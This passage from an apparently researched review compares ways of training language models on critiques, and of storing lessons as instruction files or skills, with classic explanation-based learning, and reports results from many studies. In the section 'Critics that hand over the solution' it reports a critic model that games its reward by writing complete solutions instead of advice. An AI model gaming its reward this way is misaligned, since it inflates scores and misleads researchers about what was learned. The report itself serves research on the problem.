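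Training gave more modest results. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles and tested it on 300 puzzles with more characters. It solved 50.9% after GRPO alone, about 56.4% when they added critiques, 56.7% when they added reference solutions, and 60.6% when they added both. When they added both but the model wrote its own critiques, with the reference solution in its context, it solved 59.3%. With so few test puzzles, differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

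### Putting the critique into the training text

In both forms of self-distillation, the student never has the critique in its context. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) instead trains a model on the critique's full text and calls the result a feedback-conditional policy.

Each training example starts with a critique and a problem, and the model learns to produce the answer the critique was about. For the coat problem, the input is the comment about adding discounts followed by the problem, and the target is the wrong solution that ends in $52. The model learns which kinds of comment go with which kinds of answer. To get a good answer later, a user puts a favourable comment such as "Correct and clear" before a new problem.

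This works through Bayes' rule:

```
π(answer | problem, critique)  ∝  π_ref(answer | problem) × p(critique | problem, answer)
```

The first factor on the right is how often the original model gives the answer, and the second is how often the critic would write that critique about it. Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer, $52, 70% of the time and the right answer, $54, 30% of the time. The critic writes "Correct and clear" about 90% of the right answers and, by mistake, 5% of the wrong ones. The products are 0.035 for $52 and 0.27 for $54, so with the favourable comment in front of the problem, a perfectly trained model would give $54 about 89% of the time.

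After this first stage, Luo and colleagues had the model answer new problems with favourable comments in its context. A critic commented on the answers, and the model trained on the new pairs of answers and comments. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the model and GPT-5-nano as the critic, and used the critic's scores as the rewards for GRPO.

| Method | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
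|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method did about as well as the best methods that use scores, but not clearly better. It also relied partly on scores itself, because Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage and used the critic's scores to select the favourable comments.

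The model had learned to respond to the comments, however. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of problems with a favourable comment in its context and 17.1% with a comment that described the answer as incoherent. When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, the model's answers became shorter and received more such praise, which made them shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

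A model can also learn to write the critique itself. In a second method, Song and colleagues combined ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critique from the problem and its first attempt. For the coat problem, it would learn to write that the first step adds the two discounts. This method did better than self-distillation on the puzzles and MATH500, scoring 88.0% on Knights and Knaves, but worse on stories. After training, the model could also critique and revise its own answers, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds. Critique fine-tuning and the agent training of Zeng and colleagues also train the model to write critiques.

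### Keeping the critique as text

In the last method, a developer saves the critique, or a general lesson drawn from it, and puts it in the model's context when a similar problem comes up. The model's weights don't change. The lesson from the coat problem might be "When one discount follows another, take the second off the reduced price."

Tayal and colleagues describe several early systems of this kind. Reflexion stored comments on past attempts unchanged, ExpeL compared successes with failures to extract more general advice, and Voyager stored working code. People can read, edit or delete what these systems store, as they could with an EBL rule. The model also has to find and read the right lesson each time, which again raises the question of whether the lesson helps enough to justify the extra work.

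Song and colleagues tested one text-based method, Feedback Descent, which improves a piece of text through repeated feedback and comparison. With it, the model scored about the same as before on the three puzzles, including 5.5% on Knights and Knaves. On LitBench it scored 8.25, well above GRPO and not far below self-distillation. This suggests that advice in the context can be enough to improve a story but not to give a model a reasoning skill it lacks, although one method tested on a few tasks is weak evidence.

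A critique can also help with the problem it was written for. Maniparambil and colleagues took wrong solutions by Olmo-3-32B-Think, cut each one at the sentence the critique flagged, inserted the critique, and let the model continue. On 19 problems the model had failed to solve in eight tries, 9.3% of the continuations were correct. In comparison runs, which used a fixed cutting point and a general prompt to reconsider, 4.3% were correct. The two sets of runs differed in both the cutting point and the inserted text. The critic also had the reference solution, so the result doesn't show that a model can correct itself unaided.

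### How the parts correspond to EBL

The parts of EBL have counterparts in these methods, but each pair differs in an important way:

| EBL | Training on critiques | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Domain theory | The critic's knowledge | Nobody can list what the critic knows |
| Proof | Critique | The verdict need not follow from the reasons |
| Learned rule | Change in weights, or stored lesson | Nobody can read from the weights which cases the lesson covers |
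| Operationality | The model can use the lesson without the critique | Researchers find out by testing the model after training |

Operationality is the closest match. Like "safe if lighter" in the stacking problem, a reference solution is correct but hard to use in self-distillation, because the teacher can't locate the student's mistake from it just by calculating probabilities. In Maniparambil and colleagues' experiments, the critics turned the same reference solution into a form the teacher could use.

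Through self-distillation, the model then has to learn to apply the lesson without the critique. Song and colleagues wrote that self-distillation "compiles away" the need for feedback, which is close to Dietterich's description of EBL as a form of caching. GRPO with revisions often failed at this step, because the model got better at revising with a critique but its first attempts hardly improved.

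This can be symbol-level learning, since the model may already have the knowledge to combine two discounts correctly and only need training to use it without a reminder. But a critique can contain a fact that is new to the model, for example that the shop doesn't accept coupons on sale items. If the model retains that fact, it has also learned at the knowledge level.

### A critique is not a proof

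Unlike an EBL proof, a critique can be wrong even when the critic has correct information to work from. Maniparambil and colleagues checked how often critics that had the reference solution quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error. GPT-5.2 did so for 57% to 67% of wrong solutions, depending on the task, Qwen3-8B for 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B, which was criticizing its own solutions, for 18% to 21%. Some of the misses were failures to quote exactly or to follow the required format, and the researchers used other models, not people, to identify the real errors.

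One of the small model's critiques was about a puzzle where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A character, Liam, makes a statement that has to be true, so he must be a knight. The model had wrongly judged the statement false and concluded that he was a knave. Its critique listed "Liam is a knave" as an error, described this conclusion as correct, and ended with the reference answer, in which Liam is a knight. An EBL program with an inconsistent theory could also prove contradictory conclusions, but a researcher could trace each one to particular rules.

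Training can still succeed with imperfect critiques if something else checks the result. In Song and colleagues' loss, a second attempt that follows bad advice to a wrong answer gets a low score and usually a negative A, so training makes that attempt less likely. The score has the same role as the labelled examples that let EITHER and KBANN work with flawed theories. The feedback-conditional policy has less protection because its critic supplies the comments and also largely decides which ones are favourable. Developers can also filter out bad critiques before training.

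### Knowledge from two models and many examples

The stacking theory was short enough for a researcher to find its faulty default, but a critic model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights. A false belief may also affect one critique and not the next.

EBL used the same theory to explain the example and to apply the rule. Training on critiques usually involves both the critic's knowledge and the student's, and the critic may know less than the student. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used a weaker model to criticize a stronger one, which then learned by self-distillation. The critic had to give useful guidance that wasn't misleading, but it didn't have to supply the right answer. Such guidance is closer to DeJong and Mooney's hint to try tungsten than to a complete proof, because the student has to work out the rest.

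The largest difference is the amount of data. EBL needed only one example for each rule. In Maniparambil and colleagues' larger training experiment, the model made 12,800 attempts at 320 puzzles and received roughly 1,600 to 1,800 critiques. It had also learned from a vast amount of text before it received the first critique.

A higher score after such training therefore doesn't show that the model drew a general lesson from any single critique. The model may have learned from many similar corrections, or become more likely to use a method it had already learned from text. Maniparambil and colleagues also ran a much smaller experiment, with four puzzles that the model had failed to solve in 64 tries each. Training with GRPO led it to solve one, and training with critiques led it to solve two of the other three. But they ran each method only once. They also counted solutions only to the four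 training puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons carried over to new ones.

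## Does a critique teach more than a corrected answer or a score?

EBL's critics asked whether it taught a program anything new or only made existing knowledge quicker to use. Researchers can test a version of this question for critiques by training one copy of a model on corrected answers and another on the same corrections with reasons, then comparing the two. The comparison is hard to interpret because the reasons also make the training text longer, often come from a more capable model, and may reveal the answer.

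### Critiques and corrected actions

Zeng and colleagues ran the clearest comparison. They kept the agents' attempts and the expert's annotations the same and changed only what the model learned to write after a wrong step. In one version, the model learned the corrected action with the mistake removed from its context. In the other three, the mistake stayed in the context, and the model learned to write the corrected action, the critique, or both.

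The researchers trained three Gemma 4 models and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, was also the expert. The table gives success rates on 60 customer-service tasks, which involve changing flight bookings and shop orders, and 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to buy a product that meets a request. The models had not trained on any of these tasks, and the rates are based on 16 attempts at each.

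| Task and model | Untrained | Critique and corrected action | Critique only | Corrected action, mistake kept | Corrected action, mistake removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 42.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Customer service: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 53.2% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Customer service: Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Customer service: Nemotron | 47.8% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 52.1% |
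| WebShop: Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 62.6% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| WebShop: Nemotron | 24.3% | 58.9% | 54.8% | 37.1% | 31.6% |

In all eight cases, training on both the critique and the corrected action beat training on the corrected action with the mistake removed, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, the average is 5.6 points. Four of the margins are below four points, which is small for 60 or 100 test tasks, but critiques are unlikely to have done better all eight times by chance.

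When the mistake stayed in the context, training on the critique alone also beat training on the corrected action alone in every case, by 5.0 points on average. The critique-trained models never practised the right action at the steps they had got wrong. However, a critique can make the right action obvious. One sample critique in the expert's WebShop instructions reads "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which strongly implies that the color should be selected first.

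Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models to imitate the expert's own complete attempts. On WebShop, their success rates were then between 15% and 19%, lower than before training. They had copied the expert's searching but not its decision to stop and buy. Training on critiques worked better mostly because the model learned from situations it had got into itself, rather than because it was given reasons. Gemma 4 E2B scored 19.1% after imitating the expert's attempts, 54.6% after learning corrected actions for its own attempts, and 65.3% when critiques were added.

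On customer service, imitating the expert worked slightly better than critiques for the two small Gemma models but worse for Nemotron. Mixing expert attempts and critiques gave those Gemma models their best results, 53.7% and 60.1%.

### Critiques and good answers

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, asked whether learning to criticize solutions makes a model better at solving problems. They took 50,000 questions with answers, about two-thirds in mathematics, from a collection gathered from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct, so many critiques confirmed an answer instead of explaining a mistake. The model learned to write the critique when given the question and answer.

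For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate answers. Some copies imitated the original answers, some imitated answers that GPT-4o had approved, and some imitated GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, where the models had to solve the problems themselves.

| Model | Untrained | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
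|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best form of imitation by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The 10.4-point margin is so large partly because imitation barely helped Qwen2.5-7B.

Further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B weaken two alternative explanations. When Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as ordinary solutions, accuracy was 55.2%, so longer training text was not the main cause. When GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, wrote the critiques, accuracy was 52.0%, still slightly better than the 50.4% from imitating GPT-4o's answers, so the teacher's strength doesn't fully explain the result either. The method also worked even though some critiques were flawed. The researchers checked 50 by hand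 and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, such as missed errors and objections to correct steps.

None of these tests removed the answers from the critiques. A detailed critique of a wrong solution can include the correct working, so the models may have partly learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions.

A follow-up, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), applied the method to many candidate solutions for a single problem. This is closer to EBL, which relies on one example, although each candidate solution has its own critique.

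The original results did not carry over well to a different model. In *Critique-Guided Distillation* (2025), Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same GPT-4o critiques. Its average on five mathematics tests rose only from 41.3% to 43.5%, about the same as the 43.7% it reached by imitating answers that a larger Llama model had revised. Critiques helped more on three tests of general reasoning, raising the average from 29.9% to 36.4%, while imitation raised it to 31.9%.

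But the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues found an improvement on this test, but they started from a model with no instruction training to lose. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggested that a model trained only to write critiques drifts away from writing answers. They also suggested that Qwen models benefit more because they already tend to check their work and backtrack. The second explanation is less certain, since Qwen and Llama models differ in many other ways.

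The method was also sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. With critiques from the larger Llama model, raising the learning rate fivefold, to the one Wang and colleagues had used, lowered average accuracy from 39.3% to 30.1%.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues proposed a rival method, which includes the critique in the input and trains the model to write the revised answer. It scored 46.9% in mathematics, about three points more than training on revised answers with neither the critique nor the model's first attempt in the input.

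### Critiques and scores

Song and colleagues' self-distillation experiments showed that critiques could add a great deal to scores on puzzles but little in mathematics. Results for another method conflict. *Critique-GRPO* found that its method did better than ordinary GRPO at every critique length tested. The method averaged 44.6% with a seven-token verdict, 47.1% with a step-by-step critique of about 683 tokens, and 46.0% with critiques about three times as long, so the further detail did not help.

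By contrast, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Critique-GRPO made two small models worse. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.1% before training, 31.9% after Critique-GRPO and 45.4% after ordinary GRPO. That paper used Critique-GRPO as a baseline for its own method, and the two studies used different models and training setups. The choice of setup can decide which method appears better, as in the EBL experiments that Segre and colleagues criticized in 1991.

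Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, left the agent's weights unchanged and trained a critic to advise it during a task. The critic's reward depended only on whether the agent eventually succeeded. They tested Qwen3-4B on questions that require evidence from several passages:

| Agent | Without a critic | With a trained critic |
|---|---|---|
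| Original agent | 21.6% | 46.9% |
| Agent first trained on scores | 49.7% | 63.6% |

Scores and advice each more than doubled the agent's success rate, and combining them worked best. However, the comparison involved unequal amounts of training, and the agent benefits only when the critic is present. Polezhaev and colleagues noted that their experiments don't show that advice is better than using a scoring model to choose among possible next steps. Showing this would require a comparison with matched procedures and computing budgets.

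### Critics that hand over the solution

Polezhaev and colleagues also found that a critic could earn its reward without giving advice. After a few hundred training steps on step-by-step mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the agent could simply follow.

The reward encourages the critic to supply the whole solution. Suppose a hint leads the agent to the right answer in six out of ten attempts, which gives the critic an average reward of 0.6. A complete, correct solution that the agent always copies gives it 1, the maximum. The critic is then solving the problem itself, so the agent's higher success rate doesn't show that the critic has learned to give guidance that would help elsewhere. The risk is smaller when the agent has to gather information that the critic doesn't have, for example by searching, though Polezhaev and colleagues cautioned that tool use alone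 doesn't remove it.

A critique used for training can hand over the answer in the same way. To separate the effect of the reasons from other effects, researchers can change one part of the feedback and keep everything else the same. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran several such controls on writing tasks. The main ones are:

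| Other possible cause of the gain | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The training text is longer | Use critiques as short as ordinary answers | Wang and colleagues |
| The teacher is stronger | Have a weaker model write the critiques | Wang and colleagues |
| The feedback contains the answer | Remove the answer | *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* |
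| The model gets a second try | Replace the critique with generic feedback | The same study, in training; Kim and colleagues, in revision |
| Any text that resembles a critique helps | Shuffle the critiques so that each goes with the wrong answer | Kim and colleagues, in revision |

Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise responses that scored 72.33 on average. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and generic feedback added 1.01. A critique written for a different response added only 0.55, while the correct critique added 2.78. About a third of the improvement came from having a second try, and the rest depended on what the critique said about that response. This is clean evidence that the content of a critique matters, but it doesn't show what a model retains after training, because the model had the critique in its context while revising.

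*Recovering Reliable Supervision* ran its controls in training. In its method, a student model rewrites a wrong solution from the last error a teacher has found, using the teacher's critique and the correct answer. It then learns to produce the rewritten part without this feedback. Qwen3-1.7B averaged the following on six mathematics tests:

| Feedback during the rewrite | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and answer | 54.6% |
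| Critique only | 53.7% |
| Generic feedback | 53.1% |
| Answer only | 48.7% |
| Ordinary distillation, with no rewrite | 50.1% |

Removing the answer from the critique made little difference, so the critic was doing more than giving the student the answer. When given only the answer, the student did worse than with no rewrite. The researchers thought the student had learned to state answers without working them out.

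But the critique by itself was only 0.6 points better than generic feedback, and the results varied by about half a point between training runs. The researchers changed one component at a time, so the critic apparently still determined where the rewrite began, and the generic version may have benefited from that. If so, more of the benefit came from locating the error than from explaining it. Maniparambil and colleagues similarly found that quoting the error helped a teacher react in the right place more than giving the reason did. The trained student also wrote longer solutions, which explains part of its gain, although critiques still helped when solutions were of equal length.

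None of these studies trained a model on shuffled critiques. Zeng and colleagues also didn't control for length, which is especially important in their method. Every token in a training target counts towards the loss, so adding a critique gives the wrong steps more weight relative to the steps the expert approved. When they raised the weight on approved steps from 0.1 to 0.5, success fell by 7.2 points for one model and 5.6 for another. Some of the advantage of critiques over corrected actions could therefore come from a better balance between wrong and approved steps. Training on critiques of the same length, taken from other mistakes, would help settle this.

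### What a reason can add to a label

Before the current methods existed, Hase and Bansal's *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) described when an explanation could help a model that already has the correct answers to train on. An explanation may contain information that is in neither the input nor the model's weights. It may also show which of several rules that fit the examples is the intended one. A model can receive the explanation as part of its input, learn to write it, or have it built in as a prior, a preference for some rules over others before training.

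The experiment used an artificial task. Each sequence of 20 integers starts with a code, such as 962, and then a 1 or a 2. The code 962 stands for the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. A 1 means the first two numbers matter, so the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. A 2 means the label depends on the 17s and 27s. The explanation lists the code and its four numbers.

A language model that had only the labels was right about 62% of the time when there were 500 codes and ten training examples of each. Ten times as many examples raised its accuracy to 87%. With the original 5,000 examples, it reached 98% when it could look up explanations from earlier examples with the same code. When there were only a few codes, each had many examples, and the model could work out the rules from the labels without explanations.

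Hase and Bansal then tried three existing text datasets with human-written explanations and found no improvement on any. One explanation was that not all babies are blonde, which a language model has probably already learned. The wording also mattered in unexpected ways. In one version of the artificial task, the model was right over 99% of the time when the explanation listed all four numbers, but only about 75% when it gave just the two that mattered. A person would find the shorter explanation clearer, but the model could not distinguish the two extra numbers, which were instructions, from the sequence itself.

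Some earlier studies found no benefit from training models to write explanations, but Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues later found one. This is possibly because newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so training them to write explanations also gives them practice at solving the problem.

### Outside critics and self-critique

An outside critic can give a model new facts, but self-critique uses only what the model already knows unless someone supplies more facts, so it may only make that knowledge easier to use.

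In Zeng and colleagues' self-critique experiment, Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on WebShop after training on its own critiques. These gains are less impressive given that the model, as the expert writing the critiques, had information it lacked when it attempted the tasks, including the customer's hidden instructions and, on WebShop, the details of the target product.

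To test how much this information mattered, the researchers withheld it from the expert and retrained the three smaller models on customer service. Their success rates fell by 7.5 points on average. The models still did better than before training, but the two Gemma models did worse than when they had trained only on an informed expert's corrected actions. The researchers didn't repeat this test with Gemma 4 31B criticizing itself. When they gave that model a second round of training on informed self-critique, it gained about a point on WebShop but lost four on customer service.

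Wang and colleagues had the model critique its own work while answering, without any extra information. This consistently did worse than answering directly, because the model missed errors and objected to correct solutions.

An outside critic's knowledge isn't enough to ensure better revisions. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques did not reliably lead to better revisions by the same model. A larger model given the same critique followed it more closely and improved more. They also trained an 8-billion-weight critic with a reward based on whether the model followed the advice and improved as intended. Its critiques added 2.78 points in revision, compared with 1.49 for those of a 120-billion-weight critic without this training.

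In a further test, critiques helped Qwen3-8B most when the critic had trained with that model instead of a smaller one. This fits DeJong and Mooney's view that operationality depends on what the program can do at the time.

### Recognizing an error without avoiding it

Self-critique could still help without new information if a model can recognize errors that it would otherwise make. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* provides recent evidence of this gap between recognizing errors and avoiding them. The researchers cut off a small student model's wrong solutions at various points and had a larger teacher model continue them. They focused on 85 solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve.

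The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from the problem alone, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of the student's wrong solution. Half of its failures there ended in the student's wrong answer. The teacher tended to carry on from the student's mistake. The length of the text did not cause the drop, because the teacher was right at least 93% of the time when it continued correct solutions.

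The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions, without giving it the correct answer. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real, and this share was about the same for solutions it usually failed to continue correctly as for those it usually continued correctly. The teacher could therefore often point out a mistake that it would have built on if asked to continue.

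This measures how many of the listed errors were real, not how many errors the teacher missed. Another model judged whether each listed error was real, and later steps that repeated or followed from an earlier error also counted as real errors. The evidence shows a gap between judging and producing in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the teacher was a thorough critic.

A critique helped close the gap. Three-quarters of the way through the remaining text, the teacher succeeded 14% of the time on the original solutions and 67% on rewritten ones with the critique in its context. These critiques included the correct answer, so part of the improvement may come from the answer rather than the teacher's ability to recognize errors.

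After training, the student could recover from some of its mistakes without a critique. The researchers compared it with a student trained by ordinary distillation, using problems from outside the training data. When both continued wrong solutions, the student trained with critiques succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, and about four points more often near the end. When both continued correct solutions, they succeeded equally often on average.

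## Do lessons kept as text cost more than they give?

A developer can save a critique as text for a model to reread instead of training the model on it. Reading the text takes computation whether or not the lesson applies, just as PRODIGY had to test its rules even when they didn't apply, so the utility problem could return.

Suppose a coding agent wastes 10,000 tokens because it runs a project's database tests before starting the database. A critic explains the mistake, and the developer puts a 500-token lesson in the agent's context for the next 1,000 tasks. Reading it costs 500,000 tokens. Only 20 of the tasks involve the database tests, so the lesson saves 200,000 tokens, and the developer is 300,000 tokens worse off. Minton's formula gives the loss per task:

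```
10,000 × 0.02 − 500 = −300 tokens
```

The lesson is correct, but it saves more tokens than it uses only if it applies to more than 5% of tasks. Loading it only when it seems relevant would use fewer tokens. If the agent reads a 30-token description on every task and opens the full lesson on 40 of them, including the 20 that need it, reading takes 50,000 tokens and the lesson saves a net 150,000. Many agents now work this way, but they may fail to open a lesson they need.

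The comparison with EBL is imperfect in two ways. An EBL rule that didn't apply only took time to test, whereas an irrelevant lesson in the context can change what a model does. A lesson can also help a model complete a task it would otherwise fail. Researchers therefore have to measure task success as well as the number of tokens used. They have done so for several kinds of stored text, though most of these texts did not come from critiques.

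### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how to work on the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from 11 popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked both without a file and with one that a model had written after examining the code. On the 138 tasks, they also worked with the developers' own files.

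| Instruction file | Average change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, 300 tasks | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Model-written, 138 tasks | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developer-written, 138 tasks | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up to +19% |

Given the p-values, chance could easily have produced any of these changes in success. The increase in cost from model-written files was statistically significant. Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but not significantly better than no file.

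Much of the higher cost came from following the advice in the files. Reading them doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the developers' files averaged only 641 words. The agents mostly followed the instructions, and they ran more tests and searched and read more files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. In Soar, by contrast, an expensive chunk used up time before it applied.

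Most model-written files also included an overview of the project, but agents with a file did not find the relevant code any sooner, because they could already find it by looking through the project. Hase and Bansal had similarly found that explanations did not help when they gave a model no useful new information.

Instruction files may still be useful despite these results. The tests checked whether the code worked but not whether it followed a team's conventions, and getting agents to follow conventions is a common reason for writing such a file. Gloaguen and colleagues recommended including only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

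*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up with Claude Code and Codex, covering 17 tasks from three projects and 288 scored runs. The agents worked under three conditions: with no instruction file, with the full file in their context, or with a set of topic files to consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs respectively, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few tasks the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 percentage points. Khatri estimated that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

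Khatri also examined runs that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a failure and then tried again. The project's instruction file could not have supplied the skill the agent lacked.

One instruction did seem to help. It warned that a project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran all the tests 3.67 times per attempt on average, compared with 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 with the topic files. Its working time fell by about 24%. The evidence is weak, because it covers only five tasks and Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis. But Minton's formula would predict this result for a short warning that often applies and prevents a mistake that wastes a lot of time. Khatri also cites a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced running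 time and the amount of text that agents produced.

The models wrote their files from the code, not from critiques. Developers may have added some lines to their own files after an agent made a mistake, but neither study traced where the instructions came from.

### Skills written by people and by models

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with working scripts. An agent usually reads only a short description at first and opens the rest if it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk and detecting network intrusions, with 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Skills written by people and checked by reviewers raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

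With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills:

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. One session of the model produced the self-written skills by examining the task without trying to solve it, so they came from neither critiques nor completed attempts. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

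Li and colleagues looked through some of the runs for an explanation. In 10 of 12 audited runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In a Claude Code run, the model used up its attempt writing the skill, even though it had already produced a correct answer in a temporary folder. Some skills also stated mistakes confidently. An instruction in one skill to convert measurements from millimetres made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the skill was not as clearly wrong as it seemed from the score.

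This audit doesn't fully explain the drop. Skills that an agent never opens can't mislead it, yet Codex and Gemini CLI had the largest losses. Some of their runs were missing, but counting every missing run as a success would add only about one point for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. The researchers also picked runs with extreme differences, which may not represent the rest.

The benchmark measures how much good skills can help on tasks that call for them, so the large benefit from curated skills may not carry over to an ordinary collection used on ordinary work. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the benchmark's skills were much better than those typically available online.

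The curated skills helped most when they supplied a specialized procedure. For the flood-risk task, the skill specified the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses and included the necessary commands, and the success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Gains were smaller in software engineering and mathematics, where models already know many of the usual procedures. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the success rate, for example by leading the agent to use a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

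The gains did not grow with the amount of text. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained just 0.7 points. This resembles the decline in EBL programs that stored too many rules. But each group contained different tasks, so the number or length of the skills may not be the cause.

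Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) made a similar comparison on investment tasks in *FinSkillBench*, with 17,820 runs by nine models. They scored each answer from 0 to 1. The averages below leave out one model that never scored above zero.

| Condition | Mean score | Mean tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | 38,783 |
| Curated skills | 0.528 | 35,378 |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 | 63,606 |

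Self-written skills used 64% more tokens for almost no improvement. The agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of runs, so a failure to load them doesn't explain the result. But each agent wrote its skills during a task and used them only for that task, so the extra tokens couldn't help with later tasks. The curated skills came with tested programs for the calculations, so their benefit came from working code as well as advice.

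### Skills made from earlier work

Self-written skills worked better when agents based them on completed work. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 75 tasks from SkillsBench. The agent first attempted each task without skills. If the attempt was usable, the agent turned it into a skill, tested the skill and repaired it if it failed. The agent then attempted the same task five more times with the skill.

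Average accuracy over all 75 tasks rose from 46.95% to 53.42%. With skills written by people, it was 59.67%. Codex also improved by 2.72 points, and Claude Code by 1.84 points, with skills made from their own attempts. All three agents used GPT-5.5.

MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the tasks, and Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero. On the 47 tasks, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.2%. These averages imply that without skills, the agent scored almost nothing on the other 28. The skills therefore made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do but did not help with tasks it couldn't do at all, which is close to symbol-level learning.

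Lin and colleagues also measured the number of tokens for creating a skill and for a run with and without it. Dividing the creation cost by the saving per run shows how often an agent has to reuse a skill to recover that cost:

| Agent | Creating a skill | Run without it | Run with it | Runs to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364,000 | 579,000 | 499,000 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 557,000 | 503,000 | 352,000 | 4 |
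| Codex | 446,000 | 325,000 | 922,000 | Never |

The last column is approximate because these are medians, and it leaves out the original attempts, including those that produced no skill. Codex used almost three times as many tokens with its skills, but it finished in less than half the time and its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.8%. Whether its skills were worth having depends on the value of time and correct answers as well as the price of tokens.

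The main limitation is that Lin and colleagues reused each skill on the task it came from. When they gave MUSE-Autoskill's skills to a different agent, that agent's accuracy rose from 37.24% to 51.90%, but again on the same tasks. The skills could be worth the resources they use when a task recurs, but the experiment doesn't show how well they work on new tasks.

### Lessons from judged attempts

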